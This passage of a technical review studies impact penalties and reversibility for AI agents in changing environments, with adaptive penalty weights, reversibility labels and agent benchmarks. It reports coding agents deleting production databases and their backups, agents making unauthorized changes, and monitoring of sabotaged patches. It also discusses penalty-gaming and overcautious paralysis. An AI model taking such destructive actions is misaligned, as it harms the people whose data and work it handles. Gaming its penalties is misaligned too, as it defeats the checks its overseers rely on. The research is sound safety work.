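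The penalty for self-restriction can also disappear. Armstrong's robot gets a penalty of $0.072p$ for imposing its block, but if the block counts as a change in the rules and the measure applies the new rules to both the action and the no-op, the robot reaches the blue button with no penalty.

Calculating the penalty with the robot's original actions would prevent this, but in a drifting environment those actions go out of date. If the robot's steering wears out and it can no longer turn south, a penalty based on the old actions would still apply when it moves toward or away from a button it can't reach. Whoever maintains the calculation has to find out whether the steering failed by itself or the robot disabled it.

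## How strong the penalty should be, and whether it can be adjusted as conditions change

Designers usually find the penalty weight λ by trial and error under one set of rules. If the rules change, the same weight can become too weak to prevent damage or so strong that the agent stops doing its task. A 2026 method adjusts λ while the agent runs. It keeps the average rate of losses near a chosen target even when conditions change, but it can't prevent a first irreversible loss.

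### Finding a weight by trial and error

Krakovna and colleagues chose λ by grid search. For each penalty in each environment, they trained agents with the weights 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300, and kept the weight with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. They measured performance with a function, hidden from the agent, that reflects both whether the agent finished the task and whether it did so safely. This is a fair way to compare penalties at their best. But whoever writes such a function must already know that the box must not end up in the corner, and an impact penalty is most useful when nobody knows that kind of thing. If drift creates a new kind of damage, the old function won't measure it.

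Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large penalty weight λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. In their box environment, side effects appeared only at small values of λ, so this order reduces the risk of deploying an agent with too weak a penalty. They also prove that multiplying the task reward and λ by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged. λ therefore has to increase when the agent can gain more. Suppose λ is 10 and breaking an irreparable vase gives a penalty of 0.5, so the agent loses 5 points by breaking it. The agent will leave the vase intact if the shortcut through it saves 2 points, but will break it if a blocked corridor lengthens the detour and the shortcut saves 6.

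A change in the rules can also make the same weight too strong. Suppose an agent has two jobs. In the first, it walks past the irreparable vase and can save 2 points by breaking it. The episode then ends, so the penalty of 0.5 applies only once, and the agent protects the vase if λ is above 4. In the second, it carries a parcel through ten doors along a row of eleven rooms and earns 50 points minus 1 per door. As long as the doors open from both sides, the trip has no undiscounted relative reachability penalty, and any λ above 4 works for both jobs.

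Now suppose the doors start locking behind the agent. After $k$ doors, it can no longer reach $k$ of the eleven rooms, so under the inaction baseline its penalties add up to

$$\frac{1 + 2 + \ldots + 10}{11} = 5$$

The trip is worth $40 - 5\lambda$, so the agent makes it only if λ is below 8. With λ = 10, the agent never leaves the first room, so the parcel never arrives. SafeLife agents similarly stop moving at high λ. Weights between 4 and 8 still suit both jobs, but Krakovna and colleagues' grid has no value in that range, and at λ = 3 the vase breaks.

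Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer could miss the safe range even by lowering the penalty weight in very small steps. The AI might do nothing through a million reductions, then behave dangerously after the next one. They add that there may be no safe range at all. If people notice that a powerful AI has done anything, the news could affect AI development and economic policy, and the AI may be able to predict this. It would then have to either do nothing or have a large impact.

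In a simulator, skipping the safe range does no harm, because the designer can see the broken vase and try values between 3 and 10. The warning matters more when the designer has to tune λ in the real world or when the simulator still uses the old rules, and drift makes both more likely.

A designer could instead start from a limit on impact. Lindner and colleagues point out that λ can act as a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty weight at which an agent behaves as if it had a fixed limit. This makes λ easier to interpret, but the value that enforces a given limit depends on the dynamics, so λ still has to change when they do.

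### When every action changes everything

Lindner and colleagues argue that no penalty weight λ works well in an environment that is very sensitive to small disturbances. After any action, the world soon differs in many details from how it would have been after inaction, so every action gets a large penalty. A large λ then stops the agent from acting, and a λ small enough to let it act may not prevent real damage.

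Lindner and colleagues are mainly concerned with actions that many tasks need, such as moving. If only firing a weapon had chaotic effects, a penalty that prevented it would hardly interfere with ordinary work. Better prediction makes the problem worse, because an agent with a powerful physics engine can foresee more of the differences it will make. Lindner and colleagues don't recommend limiting the agent's predictions, since it needs them to avoid side effects.

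How serious the problem is depends on the size of these incidental changes compared with the damage. Suppose the agent earns 50 points by crossing the room through the vase and 48 by walking around it. Both routes cause incidental changes with a total deviation of $D$, and breaking the vase adds $h$. The agent prefers the detour if $\lambda h > 2$, and it prefers the detour to staying put if $\lambda D < 48$. Some λ satisfies both conditions only if

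$$D < 24h$$

A moderately sensitive environment still leaves a usable range of penalty strengths, from $2/h$ to $48/D$. If drift makes the environment more turbulent, $D$ rises and the top of the range falls. The range can disappear even if the measure still registers the broken vase correctly.

The problem is worse if the measure ranks the outcomes wrongly. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction might produce a little toxic waste and another a lot of harmless waste. The penalty favors the toxic reaction unless λ is so high that the plant shuts down.

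### Ignoring the differences that don't matter

One reply is to describe the world more coarsely. Armstrong and Levinstein treat two possible worlds as the same if they agree on a long list of chosen variables. They would leave out variables that depend directly on whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use, but could keep a whole county's electricity use. Small changes in the positions of atoms would then no longer count as impact.

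Lindner and colleagues raise two objections. Chaotic effects can still reach coarse variables such as the weather. An advanced AI may also do better if it can change how it represents the world, but then its designers no longer control how coarse the description is. A coarse description can also hide things that matter, such as an invisible poisonous gas, and as with the lamp's spare parts, anything it leaves out can appear as drift.

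Another reply is to compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of single futures, as Lindner and colleagues recommend. When they wrote in 2021, they knew of no impact measure that did this. Armstrong and Levinstein had already suggested a formula:

$$R = \max_w \left|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\right|$$

Here $X$ means that the AI is turned on, and $V_w$ is the list of values that the chosen variables take in world $w$.

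This formula can miss damage when the future is very uncertain. Suppose there are a million equally likely futures, all with a whole vase, and the AI breaks the vase in every one of them without changing anything else. Each cell's probability changes by one millionth, so $R$ is one millionth, although the vase's chance of survival has fallen from 1 to 0. Total variation distance, which halves the sum of the absolute changes, would give 1. Armstrong and Levinstein say that other versions of the formula could work.

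Comparing probabilities also helps only with effects the AI can't predict. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an AI's limitations make their approach easier. As the AI's predictions improve, more incidental effects count as impact, and paralysis can return. If the penalty ignores unpredictable effects, the AI may have a reason to act through processes whose results it can't foresee.

A designer can also try to preserve options instead of states. In a chaotic world, an agent can't restore an earlier arrangement of air molecules whether it acts or not, but it may still be able to keep a whole vase on the table. If an auxiliary reward function depends only on whether the vase is whole, crossing the room hardly changes the value the agent can attain, while breaking the vase lowers it. So in the earlier inequality, $D$ is close to zero and $h$ is not.

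This works only if the reward functions ignore irrelevant details. A random function over exact physical states would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Even random functions may register a catastrophe, because a large change in an agent's power affects almost any goal. But a broken vase hardly changes an agent's power, and incidental differences could easily hide the effect.

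Relative reachability needs a similar change, because in a chaotic world the exact states within reach differ after almost any action. An appendix by Krakovna and colleagues gives the agent partial credit for reaching states similar to the target:

$$R_\delta(x;y) = \max_\pi \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-\gamma_r)\,\gamma_r^k\; \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\delta(x_k,\,y)}\right]$$

where $x_k$ is the state after $k$ steps from $x$ under policy $\pi$, and $\delta$ is a distance between states. If two states differ only in their air molecules, $\delta$ can be 0, and reaching one counts fully as reaching the other. If the distance between a whole vase and a broken one is 3, the broken one earns only $e^{-3}$, or 5%, of the credit. An infinite distance between any two different states gives back ordinary reachability.

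Preserving options seems the most promising of these replies, because it doesn't require the agent to predict less. But someone still has to decide which differences matter, and drift can make that decision outdated. For example, it may not matter which side of a door the agent is on until doors start to lock.

### A weight that responds to losses

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the fixed λ with one that changes after every step. Several overseers, such as small language models, score each action the agent is considering. Writing $q_i(s,a)$ for overseer $i$'s score and $a_0$ for a cautious baseline action, the penalty is

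$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \left|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

The agent chooses the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda\,\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is its own estimate of how useful the action is. This rule has the same form as attainable utility preservation, but any numerical score can replace the Q-values. It has no SCALE term because λ adjusts to the size of the penalty.

After each action, the method observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

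$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average loss the designer will accept, and $\eta$ is the step size. The rule comes from *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023), which calibrates decisions directly instead of the predictions behind them. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, a loss of 1 raises λ by $0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.475$, and each safe step lowers it by 0.025. It therefore takes 19 safe steps to offset one loss, which allows one loss in every 20 steps.

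The guarantee requires the agent to be "eventually safe". This means that there is some weight $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ and some number of steps $K$ such that, whenever λ stays at or above $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ for $K$ steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is low enough. The method meets this condition with $K = 1$ if the baseline action never causes a loss and every other action has a penalty above zero. Let

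$$\bar\lambda = \max_{s,\,a \neq a_0} \frac{U(s,a) - U(s,a_0)}{\Delta(s,a)}$$

or zero if this is negative. At any weight of at least $\bar\lambda$, no action's advantage over the baseline exceeds its penalty, so the agent takes the baseline action and causes no loss.

The bound follows from adding up the updates. After steps 0 to $t$, the average loss is exactly

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda_{t+1} - \lambda_0}{\eta\,(t+1)}$$

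Once λ reaches $\bar\lambda$, losses stop and λ can only fall. One update raises it by at most $\eta$, so if it starts no higher than $\bar\lambda + \eta$, it never exceeds that value. Substituting this maximum for $\lambda_{t+1}$ gives

$$\text{average loss} \le \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

The derivation makes no assumption about how states follow one another, so the bound holds under drift and even if an adversary chooses the states. But $\bar\lambda$ has to cover every situation the agent will meet, including those that drift creates.

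Suppose an agent passes one vase per step, and breaking it saves 2 points but incurs a penalty of 0.5. Walking around the vase is the baseline action, so $\bar\lambda$ is 4. If λ starts at 0, the agent breaks the first nine vases before λ passes 4. It then walks around the next twelve, while λ slowly falls, and breaks another. From then on it breaks every twentieth vase. The bound is 1.05 after nine steps, which is too loose to rule anything out, but it falls to 0.14 after 100 steps and 0.059 after 1,000. An appendix to the paper shows that this starting phase can't be shortened in general, using a similar example in which every step is a loss until λ is high enough.

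The rules in this example never change, so drift doesn't explain why every twentieth vase gets broken. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyze the same update in conformal prediction, a method that produces sets of possible answers meant to contain the true one with a chosen frequency. With a constant step size, the threshold never settles, even when conditions are stable. Shrinking the steps over time lets it settle but weakens the guarantee about the long-run average. Gui and colleagues prove that some of this conflict is unavoidable. An ideal algorithm's chance of error is always exactly on target. If the average must approach its target faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, any algorithm has to depart from that ideal more often than would otherwise be necessary, even under stable conditions.

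Drift is a good reason to accept the oscillation. If the step size shrank as $0.5/\sqrt{t}$, a loss at step 10,000 would raise λ by only 0.00475. If the rules then changed so that λ had to rise from 4 to 8, that would take more than 800 losses.

### Results in games and on the seasonal grid

The paper tests the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures that tracks 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as deception and stealing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action was, and five overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the actions for honesty, fairness and similar qualities. The baseline was the action with the fewest violations, and the loss was the number of violations beyond that minimum. Each setting had ten runs of 100 steps, which started with $\lambda = 0$ and used $\eta = 0.1$.

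| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The method kept violation rates fairly close to the targets. The rates at the 5% target were slightly too high, probably because 100 steps are too few for the early losses to average out. The effect on reward depended on the game. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the agent with a 15% target earned about as much as the agent with no penalty, but in *Pendragon Rising* it earned about a fifth less.

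The experiment doesn't match the theory exactly, because one action can add several violations and push the loss above 1, the maximum the bound assumes. Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations, so the percentages depend on its judgment. In a separate code-editing test, the method kept the rate of sabotaged patches near its targets, even when sabotage attempts suddenly became more common.

The researchers also tried the method on the seasonal grid. When they matched the adaptive and fixed weights at similar violation rates, about 23% of steps, the adaptive agent earned a total reward of 70 and the fixed one 62. Its violation rate also varied much less between runs. In the 70-step walks, though, the adaptive weight reduced harm only in summer:

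| Weight | Harm in summer | Harm in winter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.2 | 88 | 19 | 107 |
| Adaptive | 61 | 55 | 116 |

The paper defends the extra harm in winter as the right tradeoff, because fewer animals are at risk in each cell and the agent explores more. But the loss is 1 whether the agent harms one animal or ten, so the method controls how often harm happens but not how many animals are harmed each time. Over these two walks, the agent with the adaptive weight did slightly more harm in total.

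*Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses a loss that reflects both whether a violation occurs and how much it costs. The method bounds the frequency of violations and their average cost. A designer could use it to count a flood as worse than a broken vase, but its main guarantees concern long-run averages.

### What an average rate cannot protect

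If the building contains only one vase and λ starts at 0, the agent breaks the vase on the first step. The update then raises λ to 0.475, but by then no vase is left to protect. The average loss still falls toward zero, so the bound holds.

Starting with a higher λ only postpones the loss. From λ = 8, the weight drops below 4 after 161 safe steps, and the agent then breaks the vase if it still has the chance. In effect, the update automates Armstrong and Levinstein's procedure of lowering the weight until something happens. If α were set to zero, λ could only rise, so an agent that had become too cautious would stay that way. The paper acknowledges that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommends also monitoring individual actions.

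The method also needs to observe each loss. The paper shows that a delay of up to $d$ steps adds at most $d/(t+1)$ to the bound, and that random errors in the observed losses mostly average out. Errors biased in one direction may not cancel. Drift can make the delay very long, because damage that is repairable today may become permanent much later. If the repair shop closes 1,000 steps after the agent breaks a vase, the update may count the breakage as harmless until then. After 2,000 steps, a delay that long can still add about 0.5 to the bound.

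Outdated overseers can make the penalty too small for some actions while leaving it right for others. Adjusting λ can't correct this, though it can correct a penalty that is too small for every action. If every harmful action has a penalty of at least $\kappa$ and an advantage over the baseline of at most $B$, the agent is safe at any λ of at least $B/\kappa$. For the irreparable vase, this threshold is $2/0.5 = 4$. Overseers that still treat the closed repair shop as open might give the breakage a penalty of only 0.005, which raises the threshold to 400. The agent would break more than 800 further vases before λ rose from 4 to 400. The same λ also applies to everything else the agent does. If making an omelette is worth 50 points and has a penalty of 0.5, the agent stops making omelettes once λ reaches 100, so between 100 and 400 it refuses to make omelettes but still breaks vases.

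*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead chooses how far to trust a new policy before deploying it. It uses data from a policy already known to be safe and aims to guarantee a limit on the new policy's risk. This could in principle make a first loss unlikely. But it builds on conformal risk control, which assumes that the old data and the new case are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. When the dynamics drift, the order does carry information, so a guarantee based on this assumption may fail.

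The online method avoids that assumption but needs a baseline action that stays safe. Drift can make a safe default dangerous, as with the car on an icy road. Suppose the baseline action starts to cause a loss every time. Each loss raises λ by 0.475, which makes the agent more likely to choose the baseline action again. Once λ exceeds $\bar\lambda$, the agent takes no other action, even a perfectly safe one, and λ keeps rising.

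## Reversibility for software agents whose systems keep changing

Language-model agents act by calling tools, which are functions that edit a file, query a database, move a meeting or send a message. Whether an agent can undo a tool call often depends on a backup, a permission or another person, and all of these change. Much of the 2026 research on this problem gives each tool a fixed reversibility label, which can go out of date just as a snapshot of the dynamics can.

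*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents harmed people's files. Agents overwrote files in 44% of the cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. A backup may restore a deleted file, but it can't undo a password leak.

### Sorting actions into classes

*Revisable by Design* divides an agent's actions into four classes. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file is exactly reversible, because the agent can delete it. Booking a ticket is compensable, because the agent can cancel it for a fee. Deleting the only copy of some data is irreversible.

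Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, add a class for changes that are hard to recover from, for example because a human has to help. They labeled 536 tools, classifying 62% as having no effect and 21% as irreversible. An action counts as exactly undoable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

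We can translate these classes into reachability. Suppose an action takes the environment from state $x$ to state $z$. The action is exactly undoable if the agent can get from $z$ back to $x$. It is compensable if the agent cannot return to $x$ but can reach some state $y$ that the user accepts in its place, and irreversible if the agent can reach neither. The translation is imperfect because $R(z;x)$ also counts routes on which the agent waits for someone else to do the repair.

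The classes therefore resemble the unreachability measure, and they share its main weakness. Emailing one stranger and destroying a company's only database are both irreversible, so they get the same label. Waghmare and Sufi say that a class does not replace a judgment of severity. Relative reachability would distinguish the two actions if losing the database made more states unreachable, but someone would have to compute it. The label needs almost no computation because a person writes it once for each tool.

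People also disagree about the labels. *Revisable by Design* treats a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) treats it as irreversible, because the recipients have read it. Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Only 75 of the resulting ratings matched the labels, and most of the others were stricter.

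*POLAR* (2026) comes closer to computing reachability. It searches for a sequence of tool calls that would reverse an action, and derives a graded score instead of a class. But it checks that sequence against the agent's information about the current state, without fully simulating the state after the action. Such a method could detect that a backup exists but not that it expires that night.

### How an undo expires

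*Revisable by Design* computes the share of a task's tools that change nothing or are exactly reversible, which it describes as "known before execution begins". This is reasonable for a short task with simulated tools. In a real system, a fixed label for a tool's reversibility can be worse than a snapshot, because the label reflects the rules on the day somebody wrote it.

An edit becomes harder to undo once other people build on it. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent save a copy of a file and then edit the original. A second writer then changed a different paragraph. In all four test files, restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the second writer's work. A three-way merge, which uses the saved copy to tell the two sets of changes apart, removed only the agent's edit. When both had changed the same line, a person had to resolve the conflict.

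Under a starting-state baseline, the restored copy shows no deviation, although someone has lost a paragraph. The inaction baseline includes that paragraph, so it registers the loss. But it fails in another of their tests, where an agent creates a database table, someone else adds a row, and deleting the table also destroys the row. Neither the table nor the row would exist if the agent had never acted, so the deletion counts as cleanup under this baseline. The same problem arises with the shelf that holds someone's books by Friday.

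A message, by contrast, becomes irreversible when a person reads it. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible from the start. This is cautious, but too strict for a message that the agent could still recall before anyone reads it.

Reversibility labels can be too lenient or too strict, and strict labels can interrupt runs that would have succeeded. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs without attacks through a gate that requires human approval for any action unless it is harmless or can be undone exactly. Of the 770 runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, about 85% would have stopped at least once for approval. If nobody responds, the agent can't proceed, much like an agent whose penalty weight is too large.

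### Deleted databases and their backups

In April 2026, a deletion command in the cloud provider Railway's API, the interface that programs use, went from permanent to reversible. On the 13th, a customer used it to delete the wrong storage volume. In antjanlaban (2026), *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum, an employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Customers had 48 hours to undo the same deletion if they made it through Railway's dashboard, but not if they used the API.

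Later that month, a coding agent used the same command on the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and the deletion also removed the volume's backups. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

Railway recovered the data, although the deletion had also made the customer's backups appear unavailable. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway doesn't explain how, but mentions off-site disaster backups that the company keeps whether or not customers set up their own. Railway then changed the API and announced in a May 1 changelog entry that deletions through it now also had a 48-hour window (Railway, 2026).

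An agent that had learned in early April that this command was permanent would be too cautious in May. Learning the rule from the dashboard and applying it to the API would be a worse mistake. Even in the PocketOS case, the agent itself seems to have had no way to recover the data. Recovery depended on Railway's staff, so in Waghmare and Sufi's terms the deletion was hard to recover from rather than exactly undoable.

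In another incident, a command that deleted data also appeared to delete the backups needed to restore it. Alexey Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran a command that deleted everything on an outdated list of cloud infrastructure, including a database with two and a half years of course submissions. Grigorev expected to restore the database from a nightly snapshot, but the automatic snapshots had disappeared with it. Support staff at Amazon's cloud division found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and used it to restore the database 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) also reported the case.

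Grigorev's new setup includes a good test of whether repair still works. Every night, it builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it. This checks the actual recovery process without touching the production database.

### What a time-dependent label would record

Waghmare and Sufi's format has an optional field for an undo window. A designer can also label an action exactly undoable because of a saved copy, if the record states what to save, how to restore it and how long the copy will last. The system must confirm that the copy exists before it acts. Otherwise, the stricter label applies. Waghmare and Sufi did not test what happens when a copy expires or permissions change.

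A label that stays correct over time would also need to record what can close the window and how the agent can check whether it is still open. Here is what that might look like for three actions:

| | Deleted volume | Edited shared file | Sent message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way back | Restore within the undo window | Merge, using a saved copy | Recall the message |
| What closes it | 48 hours pass | Someone edits the same line | The recipient reads it |
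| What to check | Expiry time, last successful test restore | Whether the file has changed since | Read status, if available |
| What is left afterwards | Perhaps a backup that the provider holds | A merge by hand | A correction |

Only the deleted volume has a recovery deadline that the agent can know in advance. For the file and the message, the agent can at best estimate a probability, perhaps based on how quickly this colleague usually opens messages. The label should also give the date of the last check, because a provider can change its rules without telling the agent.

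Even if the 48-hour window is correct, it may go unused. Suppose people take 24 hours on average to notice a wrong deletion, with the same chance of noticing it each hour until they do. They would notice 86% of wrong deletions within the window, but only 49% if they took 72 hours on average.

An impact penalty could account for the window. If we treat the volume like the vase and let each step last an hour, the forecast rollouts described earlier give a penalty of 0.31 for a deletion with a 48-hour window, compared with 0.5 for an immediate deletion.

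### What the benchmarks keep fixed

Several 2026 benchmarks measure side effects or recovery from errors, but they mostly keep the rules fixed during a task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* gives agents requests about email, calendars and support tickets. Each task includes a trap, such as two emails that both fit the user's description. Agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%. The rate was 38.8% in runs with an ambiguous request, where agents should have asked first, and 8.4% in the others.

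The benchmark scores a run by replaying the agent's changes on the initial state and comparing them with a list of permitted changes. Only the agent changes the state during the task. The score depends on whether changes were permitted, not whether they can be reversed, so an extra comment on an internal ticket counts as a violation just as an email to the wrong customer does. The benchmark separately reports whether outsiders could see the change.

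*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) studies what agents do when a confirmation gets lost. For example, a payment goes through but the agent receives an error, so it tries again and charges the customer twice. Each agent attempts a workflow twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with the fault. In the main study, two small open models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. They recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of the cases where they had succeeded normally. Agents that simply retried caused duplicate effects in 53.3% of runs. The fault is a single event, and the tools follow the same rules before and after it.

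*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) instead starts from 129 errors that agents had made on their own. Twelve models continued from the moment after each error, with four levels of help, in 5,760 runs. The best model corrected the error and finished the task properly in 16% of its runs without help, and in 27% with a repair plan. Task success was again a poor indicator of damage. In one of the three environments, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place.

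Dokme and colleagues also tried to determine whether each error could be fixed at all, which is a reachability question. They demonstrated a fix for 57 errors, proved that 15 could not be fixed, and could not settle the other 57. The environments were simulated and the researchers could read their code, so reachability will probably be even harder to establish in a live system.

For 30 of the errors, they examined when a fix stopped being possible. In nine cases, the erroneous action itself made a fix impossible. In 14, a fix was still possible at the end, and seven were unclear. They found no case where a fix stayed possible for a while after the error and then became impossible. We would expect this in environments without expiring backups, so it isn't evidence that such cases are rare in practice.

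In the benchmark from *Revisable by Design*, the user changes the request midway through the task, but each tool's reversibility class stays fixed. An agent that undid its work only back to the first conflicting action scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and discarded an average of 0.78 finished steps per run. An agent that started over scored 3.17 and discarded 11.41 steps. Undoing only part of the work relies on earlier actions staying as undoable as they were when the agent took them.

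The tools in Kovalenko and Redchych's study also have fixed effects, but the results suggest what could go wrong if those effects changed. They trained small models to ask for confirmation before destructive actions. Models that had never seen the effect labels learned to associate confirmation with particular tool names, and asked for it much less often with unfamiliar tools. Such a model would presumably treat Railway's deletion command the same way before and after the company changed it.

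Other benchmarks do include change. In *STT-Arena* (2026), the time or the agent's location can trigger a sudden change in the environment's state. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), the behavior of tools drifts during a session, and in *AdaExploreBench* (2026), hidden rules drift and agents have to notice. Current agents showed limited ability at this kind of adaptation. These benchmarks seem to test whether agents can still work out what to do, not whether they avoid actions that have become irreversible.

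### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to give agents the same tasks while varying which ways of undoing mistakes are available during the work. An experiment could do this by combining the paired runs of Sah and colleagues with office tasks like those in *Task Success Is Not Enough*. Each task would offer a quick route that destroys something and a slower one that doesn't, as in the vase example. Some tasks would require a deletion, as an omelette requires breaking eggs, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect safety score by refusing every deletion.

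Every task would run under six conditions:

| What happens to the undo | What it tests |
|---|---|
| It is always available | Needless caution |
| It is never available | Ordinary care |
| It closes at an announced time | Planning with a forecast |
| It closes without notice | Checking before acting |
| It opens without notice | Whether old caution persists |
| It closes if the agent deletes the backup | Protecting the means of repair |

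The agents should have an easy way to check whether an undo works, such as a test restore, so that the experiment can distinguish an agent that doesn't check from one that checks and goes ahead anyway. It would be useful to compare fixed labels, labels that the system refreshes before each action, and labels with a forecast. Relative reachability can be computed exactly only in small environments, so researchers would have to test the original penalties in a gridworld with a repair shop that opens and closes.

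The experiment needs separate scores for damage and for unfinished work. With a combined score, an agent that does nothing could score the same as one that finishes every task but destroys a database. Unfinished work would include incomplete tasks, as well as requests for approval that a correct label would have made unnecessary.

Damage is harder to score because it depends on when we look. If an agent deletes a volume and finishes an hour later, the data is still recoverable when the agent finishes. The simulation should therefore continue until every recovery window has closed, with simulated users who notice only some mistakes. We would compare the result with a run in which the agent did nothing and the same windows opened and closed. That comparison doesn't capture work that other people had built on the agent's changes, so this work would need a separate check.

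Testing each agent on 40 tasks under six conditions with ten random seeds would take 2,400 runs, slightly more than *Task Success Is Not Enough* used for all its models together. Each condition would have 400 runs, enough to measure a damage rate of 15% to within about 3.5 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes.
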